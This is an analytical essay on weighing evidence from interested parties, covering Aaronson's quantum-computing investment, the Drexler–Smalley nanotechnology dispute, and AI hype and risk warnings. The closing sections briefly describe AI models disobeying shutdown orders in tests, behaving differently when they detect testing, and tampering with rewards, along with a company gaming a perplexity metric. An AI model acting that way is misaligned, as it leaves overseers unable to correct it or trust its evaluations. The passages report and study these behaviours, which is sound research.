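The April post is less clear. In it, Aaronson praised Cain and colleagues' paper three months before he invested in Oratomic, and described the paper as coming from Caltech without mentioning Oratomic. He also urged everyone to upgrade their encryption without mentioning StarkWare, though StarkWare had publicly announced his role there. Anyone who believed in the atom design only because Aaronson praised it now has a reason to be a little less confident, but a reader who worked through the paper does not.

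From now on, his praise of Oratomic should raise our belief in it less than it would have in 2025, as with any interested witness, and we should take his criticism of it more seriously. One of his readers pointed out that his criticism of its competitors is also harder to interpret. He might attack a competitor's dubious claim because it is dubious, or because he owns part of Oratomic. But he has promised to disclose any investment that creates a clear conflict of interest. The fund also advertises his ability to tell progress from hype, so he would damage his own business if people caught him promoting something bad.

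Aaronson's promise to disclose covers what he writes, but readers may also wonder what he leaves out. One reader asked why the April post hadn't mentioned that Oratomic's design has to move its atoms an enormous number of times. Aaronson replied that every large machine of this type has to do that, and asked whether Oratomic's was any worse than QuEra's. The reader agreed it wasn't. They settled the comparison by discussing the machines, although the reader still thought moving atoms billions of times would be a formidable engineering problem.

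Before July 2026, if Aaronson didn't write about a failed experiment, he had probably not heard of it or was busy. If Oratomic now misses a target and he says nothing, he may be protecting his investment, or the company may have told him something in confidence. He has said that he will tell readers when he can't speak freely, which would make an unexplained silence more suspicious. But he also warned in December 2025 that researchers would at some point stop publishing detailed estimates for breaking encryption, to avoid helping attackers, and he could stop writing about codebreaking for the same reason. Oratomic's test results, and what QuEra and Google say about them, are better evidence of its progress than whether Aaronson writes about it.

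## Molecular nanotechnology and the contest over its name

When scientists and lobbyists were fighting over molecular nanotechnology in 2003, nobody had a machine to measure, whereas researchers can settle many disputes about quantum computers by running one and measuring its errors. Much of the fight was about money, motives and who had the right to the word "nanotechnology".

### Drexler's proposal

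In ordinary chemistry, molecules move randomly in a liquid or gas and react when they collide in the right way. Eric Drexler proposed mechanosynthesis, in which machines would hold reactive molecules and bring them together so that each reaction added a few atoms exactly where a designer wanted them. Ribosomes in cells already do something similar when they build proteins by joining amino acids one at a time in the order a gene specifies.

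Drexler published the idea in 1981. His 1986 book *Engines of Creation* described "assemblers", devices that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. He later described a factory that would fit on a desk. Its smallest devices would join molecules, and conveyors would carry the resulting parts to larger devices, which would assemble them. He argued that it would be extremely productive, because a moving part a million times smaller can repeat its motion a million times as often.

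Drexler claimed that physics allows such machines, that engineers can make them fast and reliable, and that they would transform medicine and industry. He expected this within "a few decades", according to MIT Technology Review. Forty years after the book, nobody has built an assembler, so he was probably too optimistic about the date.

### How the word changed its meaning

People disagreed about what "nanotechnology" meant even before governments spent heavily on the field. The journalist Simson Garfinkel found that the director of a laboratory at Cornell used the word for making ever smaller devices with chip-making techniques, while a chemist at MIT used it for synthetic organic chemistry.

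In January 2000 President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a federal research programme that began with about $500 million. According to the essay *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?*, he quoted the physicist Richard Feynman, who had asked in 1959 what would happen if we could arrange atoms one by one. But most researchers who took up the name worked in established fields. In *Small, but Determined*, Mody (2004) lists surface scientists, molecular biologists, electrical engineers and many others, and says that even policy specialists struggled to define what they had in common.

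By 2003 Drexler was complaining that "nanotechnology" had become "little more than a marketing term" for work that scientists had been doing for decades. The article that quotes him, *"Nano" a Gigantic Label*, also quotes Mark Ratner, who wrote an introductory book on nanotechnology and agreed that scientists were dressing up their research with the name. Kiel University's *Nano Things and Giga Nonsense*, a materials science teaching text, jokes that scientists sometimes need new words to get money out of politicians, and that "nano" worked admirably.

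Scientists could relabel their work as nanotechnology without lying. A chemist who had studied paint pigments for 20 years could truthfully call the smallest grains nanoparticles in the next grant application. The new label was hype only if it led the funder to expect something the chemist couldn't deliver, such as machines that build things atom by atom. Some politicians seem to have expected such machines. During the debate on a nanotechnology bill in November 2003, one congressman spoke of moving to "an age of self-replication".

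### The study that Congress dropped

An early version of that bill called for a study of whether molecular manufacturing, Drexler's newer name for his proposal, was technically sound. If it was, the study would also suggest a timetable and a research agenda. Late in the process, someone changed the subject of the study to "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves into a structure without a machine to place them. The New Atlantis pointed out in 2004 that scientists had already achieved self-assembly, so no study was needed to find out whether it was possible.

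Drexler's supporters blamed the NanoBusiness Alliance, which represented companies doing mainstream nanotechnology. Its president, Mark Modzelewski, mocked them as "denizens of their mom's basements" who had imagined a conspiracy. But another Alliance official had already told a reporter that the group had approached Senator John McCain's staff to have the study removed.

The Alliance's effort to influence a law is the clearest candidate for rent-seeking in the dispute, since its members had an interest in keeping federal money and public goodwill for their own kind of work. But to show that they were seeking rents, a critic would need to know whether they received more money than the work required. The Alliance may also have sincerely thought that Drexler's ideas were nonsense and that studying them would waste public money.

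Drexler's side had interests too. He chaired the Foresight Institute, which he had co-founded to prepare society for such technologies, and he wanted a coordinated national effort to build them. Such an effort would have brought money and status to the few people who had worked on the idea. Drexler could say that the Alliance was protecting a subsidy, but Modzelewski could equally have said that Drexler was lobbying for one.

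Drexler was asking for an independent review, which could have gone badly for him, while the Alliance was trying to prevent one. If the Alliance had been sure that the reviewers would reject Drexler's ideas, it would have had a reason to welcome the study. Its opposition therefore suggests that it was not sure, but only weakly, because it may have feared headlines about self-replicating robots whatever the reviewers concluded.

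### Fingers, enzymes and solvents

Drexler's best-known scientific opponent was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, cage-shaped carbon molecules. Smalley had campaigned for a national programme of nanoscale research and worked on carbon nanotubes. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces four letters between the two men that *Chemical & Engineering News* published in December 2003.

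Smalley had made two objections in *Scientific American* in 2001. The "fat fingers" problem is that an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms near a reaction, but the fingers are themselves made of atoms and wouldn't fit. The "sticky fingers" problem is that an atom would stick to the finger holding it, so the assembler couldn't release it.

Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms are already bonded to one another. He wrote that enzymes and ribosomes also work without fingers.

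Smalley answered that positioning whole molecules would need even more fingers, because there would be more atoms to control. On the comparison with enzymes, he argued that an assembler using something like an enzyme would need water, and so could not make anything that water destroys. Cells can't make a crystal of silicon, or steel, or most other materials that modern technology depends on. If the assembler used some other liquid, or none, Smalley asked what the chemistry was.

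Drexler said his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would replace solvents and random motion, and groups of atoms placed next to the reaction could reproduce some of a solvent's effects. Keeping molecules apart until they were needed would prevent most unwanted reactions. If two molecules still gave the wrong product, the designer could change the molecules, their positions or the groups beside them, or choose a different product.

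Smalley thought this underestimated the difficulty. He wrote that pushing two molecules together would produce a reaction, but usually the wrong one. Atoms have to follow a particular path as their bonds change, and he thought a few simple mechanical movements couldn't guide them along it. He had seen no convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

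This last objection was the strongest because it didn't depend on fingers and experiments could test it. The letters also contain much about motives and fear, which the table separates from the technical claims.

| Passage | Writer | Does it bear on feasibility? |
|---|---|---|
| Enzymes need water, which limits what they can build | Smalley | Yes |
| Positioning molecules prevents most unwanted reactions | Drexler | Yes |
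| Few reactions will work reliably | Smalley | Yes |
| The analysis has survived a decade of scrutiny | Drexler | Indirectly: it depends on who checked it, and how |
| Drexler has no working strategy, so he implicitly agrees that the idea can't work | Smalley | The lack of a strategy does; the guess about what Drexler thinks doesn't |
| Smalley fears that warnings of danger will hinder funding | Drexler | No |
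| Failing to develop the technology would be like "unilateral disarmament" | Drexler | No |
| "You and people around you have scared our children" | Smalley | No |

Drexler seems to have been right about what worried Smalley. Baum also reports that Smalley believed speculation about the dangers threatened public support for nanotechnology. Smalley's remark about children was based on 30 essays by Houston schoolchildren. Nearly half of the children assumed that self-replicating robots were possible, and most were deeply worried.

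### The 2006 review

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, carried out the study that the law required. Their committee was supposed to consider only self-assembly but chose to look at molecular manufacturing too, so the change of wording did not prevent a review. The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) gives the committee's conclusions.

The committee quickly accepted that self-assembly could make materials and simple devices. It doubted that simple self-assembly could make very complex devices, because the process has no way to correct errors. If each joint has a small chance of going wrong, a product with enough joints will almost always contain a mistake.

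The committee found Drexler's ideas harder to judge. His arguments used accepted science, but nobody had demonstrated many of the key steps. The committee compared his work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on using rockets to explore space, which was also about machines that nobody could yet build. It concluded that no one could reliably predict which reactions Drexler's proposed systems could perform, how fast they would run or how many errors they would make. It recommended funding researchers who could produce experiments linked to the theory.

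The committee endorsed neither Smalley's claim that assemblers were impossible nor Drexler's claim that the case for them was sound. It did describe evidence that biological systems can be modified to work in conditions far outside those of a living cell, which gave Smalley's opponents some support on one point.

### Who got the money, and what that tells us

The experiments didn't follow quickly. Around the fiftieth anniversary of Feynman's talk, Adam Keiper wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that no federal research money had gone to Drexler's kind of nanotechnology, not even to basic exploratory experiments. The Foresight Institute's *Recent commentary* reprints the passage. The highest estimate of the federal programme's spending since 2001 is a little over $45 billion.

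Rivalry over funding can help explain the contest over the name. Chemists and materials scientists were numerous and had laboratories and an industry association, while Drexler had a small institute and a frightening scenario involving robots. But this explanation works equally well whether or not assemblers are possible, and the lack of results from experiments nobody funded is poor evidence that they would have failed.

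*Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s* makes this mistake when it treats Smalley as largely vindicated. It points out that the field's great successes, such as the lipid particles that carry mRNA vaccines and the quantum dots in television screens, came from chemistry and not from machines that place atoms. These successes show that the money was not wasted. But almost all of it went to chemistry, so we would expect the successes to come from there even if Drexler's approach could also have worked.

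American politics can't fully explain why Drexler's route wasn't funded. Richard Jones, whose book *Soft Machines* is critical of Drexler's designs, estimated in a letter to The New Atlantis that only a quarter to a third of the world's nanotechnology research took place in the United States. He said the American quarrel was irrelevant in countries such as China, Korea and Japan. If Drexler's route had looked promising to chemists there, some government might have paid for it. The lack of such funding is a modest reason to think the engineering looked hard to people with no stake in the quarrel, though they may simply have had easier projects to fund.

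### Locklin's critique and two ways to answer an authority

The blogger Scott Locklin attacked the whole field as premature speculation that had produced nothing useful. He also dismissed nuclear fusion and quantum computing. He suggested that Drexler had made serious mistakes in physics, but one reader thought he wasn't very clear about what they were.

In an online discussion of this critique, someone mentioned Smalley, the Nobel laureate who disagreed with Drexler. Another participant replied that Smalley had endorsed a book on intelligent design and declared that evolution could not have occurred. The participant suggested that if Smalley had underestimated what evolution could build out of molecules, he might also have underestimated what engineers could build.

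This is a fair reason to rely less on Smalley's reputation, since the two judgements are at least related, but it doesn't answer his question about which reactions will work without water. People have treated Drexler the same way. One commenter on *Is Molecular Nanotechnology "Scientific"?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, listed as warning signs that Drexler had earned his doctorate long ago and had no university position. We could accept both criticisms without learning anything about assemblers.

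Another participant in the Locklin discussion asked for a critique that identified a specific design in Drexler's book, by page, and explained why it wouldn't work. Only a critique of this kind could settle whether the ideas are correct. Suppose a critic says that a particular gear in *Nanosystems* would jam because two of its surfaces would bond together. Chemists can check that claim by calculation whatever they think of Drexler, and if their results differ, they can look for the error. The flaw would refute only that design, but if every possible gear had it, the critic would have a reason to reject the whole approach.

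The LessWrong post, from the other side of the dispute, similarly argues that Drexler's machines are the best guess from known physics, but that the guess could contain a hidden flaw. It says nobody will know for certain until someone builds the machines.

### Placing atoms in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have now begun to do the experiments. In December 2025 a team from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, described a new kind of microscope in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025). An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp metal tip over a flat surface. This one moves a flat silicon chip over a surface dotted with tall molecules, and each molecule serves as both a probe and a tool. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode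 STM*, used it to place carbon like this:

1. They chose a molecule that stood upright on three legs and carried a pair of carbon atoms, capped with iodine.
2. They removed two hydrogen atoms from the chip's hydrogen coating, at the place where they wanted the carbon.
3. They knocked the iodine off the molecule with a voltage, which left the carbon pair ready to react.
4. With the voltage off, they brought the chip closer in tiny steps until the carbon bonded to the silicon.
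5. They pulled the chip away. The carbon pair broke off the molecule and stayed on the chip.

The first placement worked in 184 of 197 attempts. Cowie and colleagues also arranged nine carbon pairs in an X and made a four-atom chain by placing one pair on top of another.

These results answer part of Smalley's objection. The reactions took place in a vacuum, without enzymes or a solvent, and the carbon did not stay stuck to the tool. The results also support Drexler's remark about changing the conditions. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* that, on bare silicon, the same tool left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. When they replaced one germanium atom in the tool with carbon and shortened its legs, it removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts.

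Smalley's list of reactions is still short: removing hydrogen, removing silicon, adding a carbon pair to silicon, and adding a carbon pair to another carbon pair. The chemistry can also be hard to predict. A simple comparison of bond strengths suggests that the carbon is slightly more likely to stay on the tool than to move to the chip, but a fuller simulation of the movement predicts that it will move to the chip.

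The work is also very far from a factory. Cowie and colleagues needed four transfers to build two of the four-atom chains side by side, and at their success rates about 70 percent of attempts would complete all four. If each placement succeeded 93 percent of the time, a structure that needed 100 placements would come out perfect about once in a thousand tries. Drexler had predicted a million operations a second with the reliability of a computer's switches, but Cowie and colleagues worked at 4 degrees above absolute zero and took a new image after each small step. Error correction would help, and Blue and colleagues did remove one silicon atom they had accidentally left on the surface. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, a sympathetic account, accepts that the experiments are not an assembler.

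Other laboratories can move far more atoms, but for different purposes. A team from MIT (2026), Oak Ridge National Laboratory and other institutions has moved tens of thousands of atoms within a material in minutes, at room temperature. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) describes an AI system, also developed by Oak Ridge researchers, that manipulates individual molecules. Neither result shows that a machine can build a complicated object by joining reactive molecules, though faster and more automatic control could help anyone trying to do so.

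The people placing carbon atoms have a strong interest in the outcome. According to Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, the company grew out of Nanofactory Corporation. Its authors include Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who have argued for this technology for decades. It holds patents and has received money from the Canadian government, so a critic could now accuse Drexler's allies of rent-seeking, the charge they once made against the NanoBusiness Alliance. The company also keeps the data behind Blue and colleagues' paper private, although it will consider requests from academics. These are good reasons to want another laboratory to repeat the work. The papers describe the molecule, the surface and the movements, so a rival group with the right microscope could try to place a carbon pair and count how often it stays.

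## Artificial intelligence, where promises and warnings are both called self-serving

Nobody has built a molecular assembler, so we can't yet check most of what Drexler and Smalley predicted. Neural networks, the technology behind most current AI, also began with bold publicity and a fight over research money, but we know how they turned out.

### The perceptron

In July 1958 the US Navy showed reporters a computer program by Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist it was funding. The program simulated a perceptron, a simple neural network, and after about fifty attempts it could tell whether a card had a mark on the left or on the right. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". The Navy hoped that in about a year, for $100,000, it would have a perceptron that could read and write.

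A perceptron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results, and outputs yes if the total is above a threshold. Training runs it on examples and adjusts the weights after each wrong output.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, at MIT, preferred programs that followed explicit rules, and supporters of the two approaches competed for the same military research money. In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, they proved that a perceptron can never learn some simple tasks. Suppose it has two inputs, each either on (1) or off (0), and should answer yes only when exactly one is on. Call the weights *a* and *b* and the threshold *t*.

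- With one input on, the answer should be yes, so *a* > *t* and *b* > *t*.
- With both off, the total is 0 and the answer should be no, so *t* ≥ 0.
- With both on, the answer should be no, so *a* + *b* ≤ *t*.

The first line implies that *a* + *b* is more than 2*t*. Since *t* isn't negative, 2*t* is at least *t*, which contradicts the last line, so no weights will work.

Papert admitted in 1988 that there had been some hostility behind the book, and that he and Minsky were partly driven by seeing money go to work they considered misguided. This doesn't affect the algebra. But they also wrote that, in their intuitive judgement, networks with several layers would prove sterile too, which was unproven and wrong. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised a way to train networks with several layers, which can easily learn the task above. Someone who knew about the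 rivalry in 1969 had good reason to discount the guess about layers, but not the theorem.

Neural networks now recognise faces, translate speech and write essays, so Rosenblatt was right that a machine could learn such tasks from examples by adjusting its connections. The timetable was wrong by decades, and nobody has shown that any of these networks is conscious. The networks that succeeded also had more layers, a better training method and far more computing power than his.

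The Navy's forecast was also hype when it was made, including the parts that later came true, because a machine's ability to tell left from right was hardly any evidence that a machine would soon read. A sceptic in 1958 would have been right to bet against a reading machine within a year or two, but wrong to conclude that learning machines were bogus.

### The Erdős problems

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of hard problems, and another mathematician, Thomas Bloom, runs a website that tracks which ones are open. Nusca (2025), in *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*, reports that Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved the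 problems. "Open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. Demis Hassabis, head of the rival company Google DeepMind, called it embarrassing. The post soon disappeared, and OpenAI staff who had spread the claim apologised.

eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* quotes an earlier post in which the mathematician Mark Sellke more carefully described the problems as "listed as open". Weil exaggerated this to "previously unsolved". He may have misread Sellke, or may have had less reason to check a claim that was good for his company. The Decoder points out that another OpenAI researcher used the ambiguous phrase "found solutions" even though he knew what GPT-5 had done.

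Bloom could see that the problems already had solutions without knowing why Weil had exaggerated. The solutions were correct, and only the claim that they were new was false. Finding them was still useful. The mathematician Terence Tao saw tedious work like literature searches as the most immediate use of AI in mathematics, according to The Decoder.

AI soon did help solve open problems, so the episode was not proof that it couldn't. The Lean project, which develops a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, lists proofs of previously open Erdős problems in its news for January 2026 and credits them to people and AI working together. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on the Computational Complexity blog, notes that OpenAI wrote its results entirely in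 Lean. OpenAI had at least as much to gain from this announcement as from the one it had to withdraw.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. It implies, for example, that a standard formula for the number of primes below a trillion, about 37.6 billion, is off by at most about 1.1 million. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. Anthropic had filed to go public less than four weeks earlier, and its shares had begun trading on 19 November.

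Caixin's *证明黎曼猜想，是一场踩中IPO节点的意外吗* (2026), an opinion piece on whether the timing was an accident, argues that mathematical proofs have become the most cost-effective publicity for AI companies. It reports that Alpöge conceded the timing was terrible but denied that the release was a publicity stunt, saying he had finished the last check only the day before. The piece replies that the stock market had rewarded the company whatever his motives. But according to Tangermann's *Anthropic Stock Slumps Below IPO Price* (2026), the shares fell below their $83 offer price the day the Caixin piece appeared, and touched $76. This doesn't show that Anthropic had nothing to gain, since the price might have fallen further without the proof.

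We don't have to settle the question of motive to know whether the proof is correct. Alpöge wrote it in Lean, in 17 million lines, which is far more than anyone could read. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. They had checked several things that could have gone wrong:

- A proof can be valid but prove something weaker than its title suggests. Experts had already vetted a statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.
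- The files might have worked only on his computer. Dozens of people compiled them and got the same raw proof.
- The software that checks the steps might have had a bug. Several checkers, by different people and in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with their own proof that they can't accept a false one, as long as standard set theory is sound.
- Hidden code in the files might have interfered with the checking. The checkers ran on an exported copy that could not execute anything.

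Sutherland (2026), one of the people who ran these checks, says in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that he used Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming tool. That would be worrying if his were the only checks, but other people wrote the checkers, and still others repeated the work.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a test in which Claude put the chance of such a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05 percent. If we start from that estimate, and an Anthropic mathematician is 20 times as likely to announce a proof that exists as one that doesn't, his announcement raises the probability to only 1 percent. If a correct proof is also a million times as likely to pass the checks as an incorrect one, the probability rises to 99.99 percent. The checks alone would have raised it to 99.8 percent. These ratios are invented,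 but with any realistic ones the checks would provide nearly all the evidence.

The certificate doesn't show how much of the work Claude did. Alpöge wrote that he chose the approach, by combining two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting, and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". This claim helps sell Claude, and it rests mostly on an employee's word, although he gave up some personal credit by making it. Anthropic could support it by publishing the full record of his sessions with the model.

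Caixin also points out that many real-world problems are slower, more expensive and less certain than mathematics. A computer can check a proof in hours, but nobody can check a new drug or a city plan that way. Success in mathematics is therefore limited evidence of success on these other problems, and that would be true even if Anthropic had no profit motive.

### The charge against warnings

AI companies also warn that their technology could cause a catastrophe, and critics call this self-serving too. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, published by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, compares these warnings with the tobacco industry's response to evidence of harm. In December 1953 cigarette executives met in New York and decided to call for more research. He argues that AI executives distract politicians from present harms such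 as discrimination and deepfakes by talking about the end of civilisation, and that they imply only they can control what they have built. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the executives' warning about extinction and then praised voluntary rules that American companies had designed. Some months later, according to Kayser-Bril, she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

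Other critics emphasise regulatory capture, in which regulated firms steer regulation to their own advantage. Schneier and Sanders (2023), in *AI Risks*, argue that the rules some leading companies proposed would be expensive to follow and would protect those companies from start-ups. If every AI company had to pay for a $10 million safety audit each year, the audit would cost 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and half the revenue of one that earns $20 million.

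The charge combines three kinds of claim, which need different evidence.

| Kind | Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Executives warn of catastrophe because it helps their companies | Internal documents, or warnings that began when the profits did |
| Policy | The warnings weaken rules against present harms | Rules that became weaker, and signs that the warnings were the reason |
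| Risk | AI is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe | Tests of AI systems and arguments about future ones |

Kayser-Bril infers the motive from the benefits and has no document that reveals it. His best evidence is that Elon Musk and others called for a pause in March 2023 and then didn't pause. Musk had just founded an AI company. But a company that pauses alone loses ground to its rivals without stopping them, so someone who sincerely wanted everyone to pause might still carry on if nobody else paused.

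The history also counts against the idea that companies invented the danger to sell products. In 1965, when there was hardly any AI industry, the mathematician I. J. Good described how a machine might repeatedly improve its own intelligence. Sam Altman wrote in early 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. He may have repeated the warning since then because it was useful, but that would not explain why he first made it.

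In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) break the distraction argument into explicit premises and find most of them unsupported. One premise is that talk of extinction increases investment. Investment in generative AI rose about eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry about extinction. Another premise is that such talk leads politicians to neglect present harms. But California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

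The California example shows that politicians can act on present harms while people are discussing extinction, but they might have done more without that discussion. In Kayser-Bril's European example, von der Leyen talked about extinction before she tried to weaken the law, but ordinary lobbying over costs could have produced the same result. To separate these explanations, someone would have to find out what the officials who wrote the amendments had read and whom they had met.

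Kayser-Bril says little about the risk itself, except that the warnings rely more on *Terminator* and *The Matrix* than on facts. Even if he is right about every executive's motives and about the AI Act, AI might still be dangerous. In the tobacco case, people learned from studies of smokers that smoking causes cancer, and the companies' motives only explained why they had denied it.

A rule can help the companies that asked for it and also be worth having. Certifying a new airliner is so expensive that it keeps small companies out of the business, but it also prevents crashes. A critic who suspects regulatory capture should look for a version of the rule that gives the same protection with less advantage to big companies, such as an audit whose cost depends on the size of the model.

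### Replies to the charge

Companies don't usually say that their own product may kill their customers. If people believed the warnings, governments might well restrict the industry or close it down. Such statements have begun to cause trouble for the companies. *Block the IPO* (Scherer, 2026) reports that in October 2026 New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, asked Anthropic to pause its share offering, citing the company's own statements about the pace of AI. In November, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued five AI developers to block further work on the most advanced models, citing the warnings of company leaders (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026).

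These costs make it only slightly less likely that the warnings are just advertising. Anthropic sold its shares anyway, and the lawsuit may fail. Executives may also have assumed, when they first warned of extinction, that hardly anyone would take them seriously enough to act. A warning would then have seemed a low-risk way to impress investors.

The charge also doesn't fit many of the people who issue warnings. Swoboda and colleagues point out that academics, politicians and others without an executive's interests signed the best-known statement on extinction risk in 2023. Hinton left Google that year, saying he wanted to talk about AI's dangers without considering how this affected the company. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026), the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that month, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that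 neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly.

Resignations like Coxon's usually cost money, so they are good evidence that some people inside the companies believe the warnings, but weaker evidence that the warnings are true. The newsletter also reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 percent but judged current models to be low-risk. He stayed at the company, so the two men may agree about the danger but disagree about whether it is better to work on it from inside.

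### Everyone else's interests

If we discount what AI executives say because of their interests, we should do the same for their opponents. Schneier and Sanders note that some investors in AI start-ups were fighting regulation. While he was president of global affairs at Meta, which develops AI, Nick Clegg called predictions about AI's future abilities speculative. Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, writes that people who oppose regulation often have a financial or personal interest in speeding up AI. He is probably right about their interests, but their arguments could still be good. Newsom said the bill he vetoed ignored smaller, specialised models that might be just as dangerous. We can assess that claim by examining what smaller models can do.

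Safety charities receive more donations when people are afraid of AI. Swoboda and colleagues' paper has an author who works at the Future of Life Institute, the charity that organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause. Readers have some reason to check whether the paper's choice of examples is fair, and it relies on a few cases from the United States. AlgorithmWatch campaigns against present harms, so it loses attention when politicians worry about extinction instead.

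Academic critics have careers, grants and books at stake, whichever side they take. Timnit Gebru, who regards talk of extinction as a diversion, lost her job at Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper about the risks of large language models. If Hinton's departure from Google makes us take him more seriously, hers should count in the same way. They disagree about which dangers matter most, and we can't tell who is right by comparing what they gave up.

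Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, was asked to stop talking about catastrophe because it drew attention away from human-rights harms. He answered that nobody tells people to stop discussing climate change for the sake of child labourers. He also argued that both camps want public oversight of AI and should work together to get it. This seems right for rules that serve both purposes, such as a requirement to let outsiders inspect a model. But a regulator with twenty inspectors needs some estimate of each danger to decide how many should look for biased hiring software and how many for AI that could help people make biological weapons.

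### OpenAI's proposal for capability limits

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before exceeding each one. The suggested metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

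Self-interest could explain why AI companies would support limits on AI development. The rivals in Tullock's contest would all gain if they agreed to spend less. AI companies spend enormous sums to stay ahead of one another, so an agreement to slow down could save them all money even if AI were harmless. But the same agreement would also be sensible if AI were dangerous, because no company wants to slow down alone. Choosing between these explanations would take a lot of work and still wouldn't tell us whether the limits would make anyone safer.

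It is more useful to ask whether perplexity is a good measure. We calculate it by giving a model some text and recording the probability the model assigned to each word that actually came next. Suppose the probabilities for three words are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. We multiply them, take the cube root because there are three, and get 0.25. The perplexity is 1 divided by this, or 4, which means the model was as uncertain on average as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity.

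Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures on this measure and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also said it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks.

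A company could cheat by adding a step that halves all its model's probabilities and spreads the remainder thinly over thousands of unlikely words. If the model had given the right word a probability of 0.8 every time, its perplexity would double from 1.25 to 2.5. The model would look much less capable, but its first choice would be the same as before. Inspectors could try to forbid such tricks, but they would need access to the model to find them.

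The objection about reinforcement learning is more serious because it applies to honest companies too. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at writing software or running experiments without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company near the limit would therefore put its effort into reinforcement learning. Bengio lists tampering with rewards among the ways such systems could go wrong, so the limit might encourage a riskier method.

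Kaplan works for Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, and might prefer a measure on which his company does well. But anyone with access to two models of equal perplexity can test his first objection by giving both the same tasks. If one does far better, he is right about the measure. Companies could still agree on limits and use another measure, such as how long a task a model can finish without help.

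### Which warnings we can test

Researchers can already test claims about what present systems do. They can give a model a goal in a simulated office, tell it to shut down, and count how often it disobeys. They can ask untrained volunteers to plan a laboratory procedure, half of them with a model's help, and compare the plans. Swoboda and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers got an AI system for designing medicines to suggest thousands of possible chemical weapons. These tests have limits, since a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, and producing a weapon takes much more than a list of molecules. But sceptics and believers can run the same tests and compare results.

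No one can test whether humans would keep control of a system far more intelligent than any that exists, so the arguments on both sides are about what such a system would probably do. Bengio argues that a system with almost any goal may try to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whom Schneier and Sanders cite, expects the dangers to arrive gradually enough for people to change course. Experiments on current models can make either argument more or less plausible, but far more intelligent systems may differ from these models in ways nobody has thought of.

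Probabilities of extinction are especially hard to check, partly because nobody would be left to check them if extinction happened. Bengio cites a survey from December 2023 in which the median AI researcher gave a 5 percent chance of extinction-level harm. Suppose one expert puts the chance of extinction within a decade at 10 percent, another puts it at 0.1 percent, and we think each is equally likely to be right. If we are all still here after ten years, our confidence in the first expert should fall only from 50 percent to 47, because that expert also thought we would probably survive.

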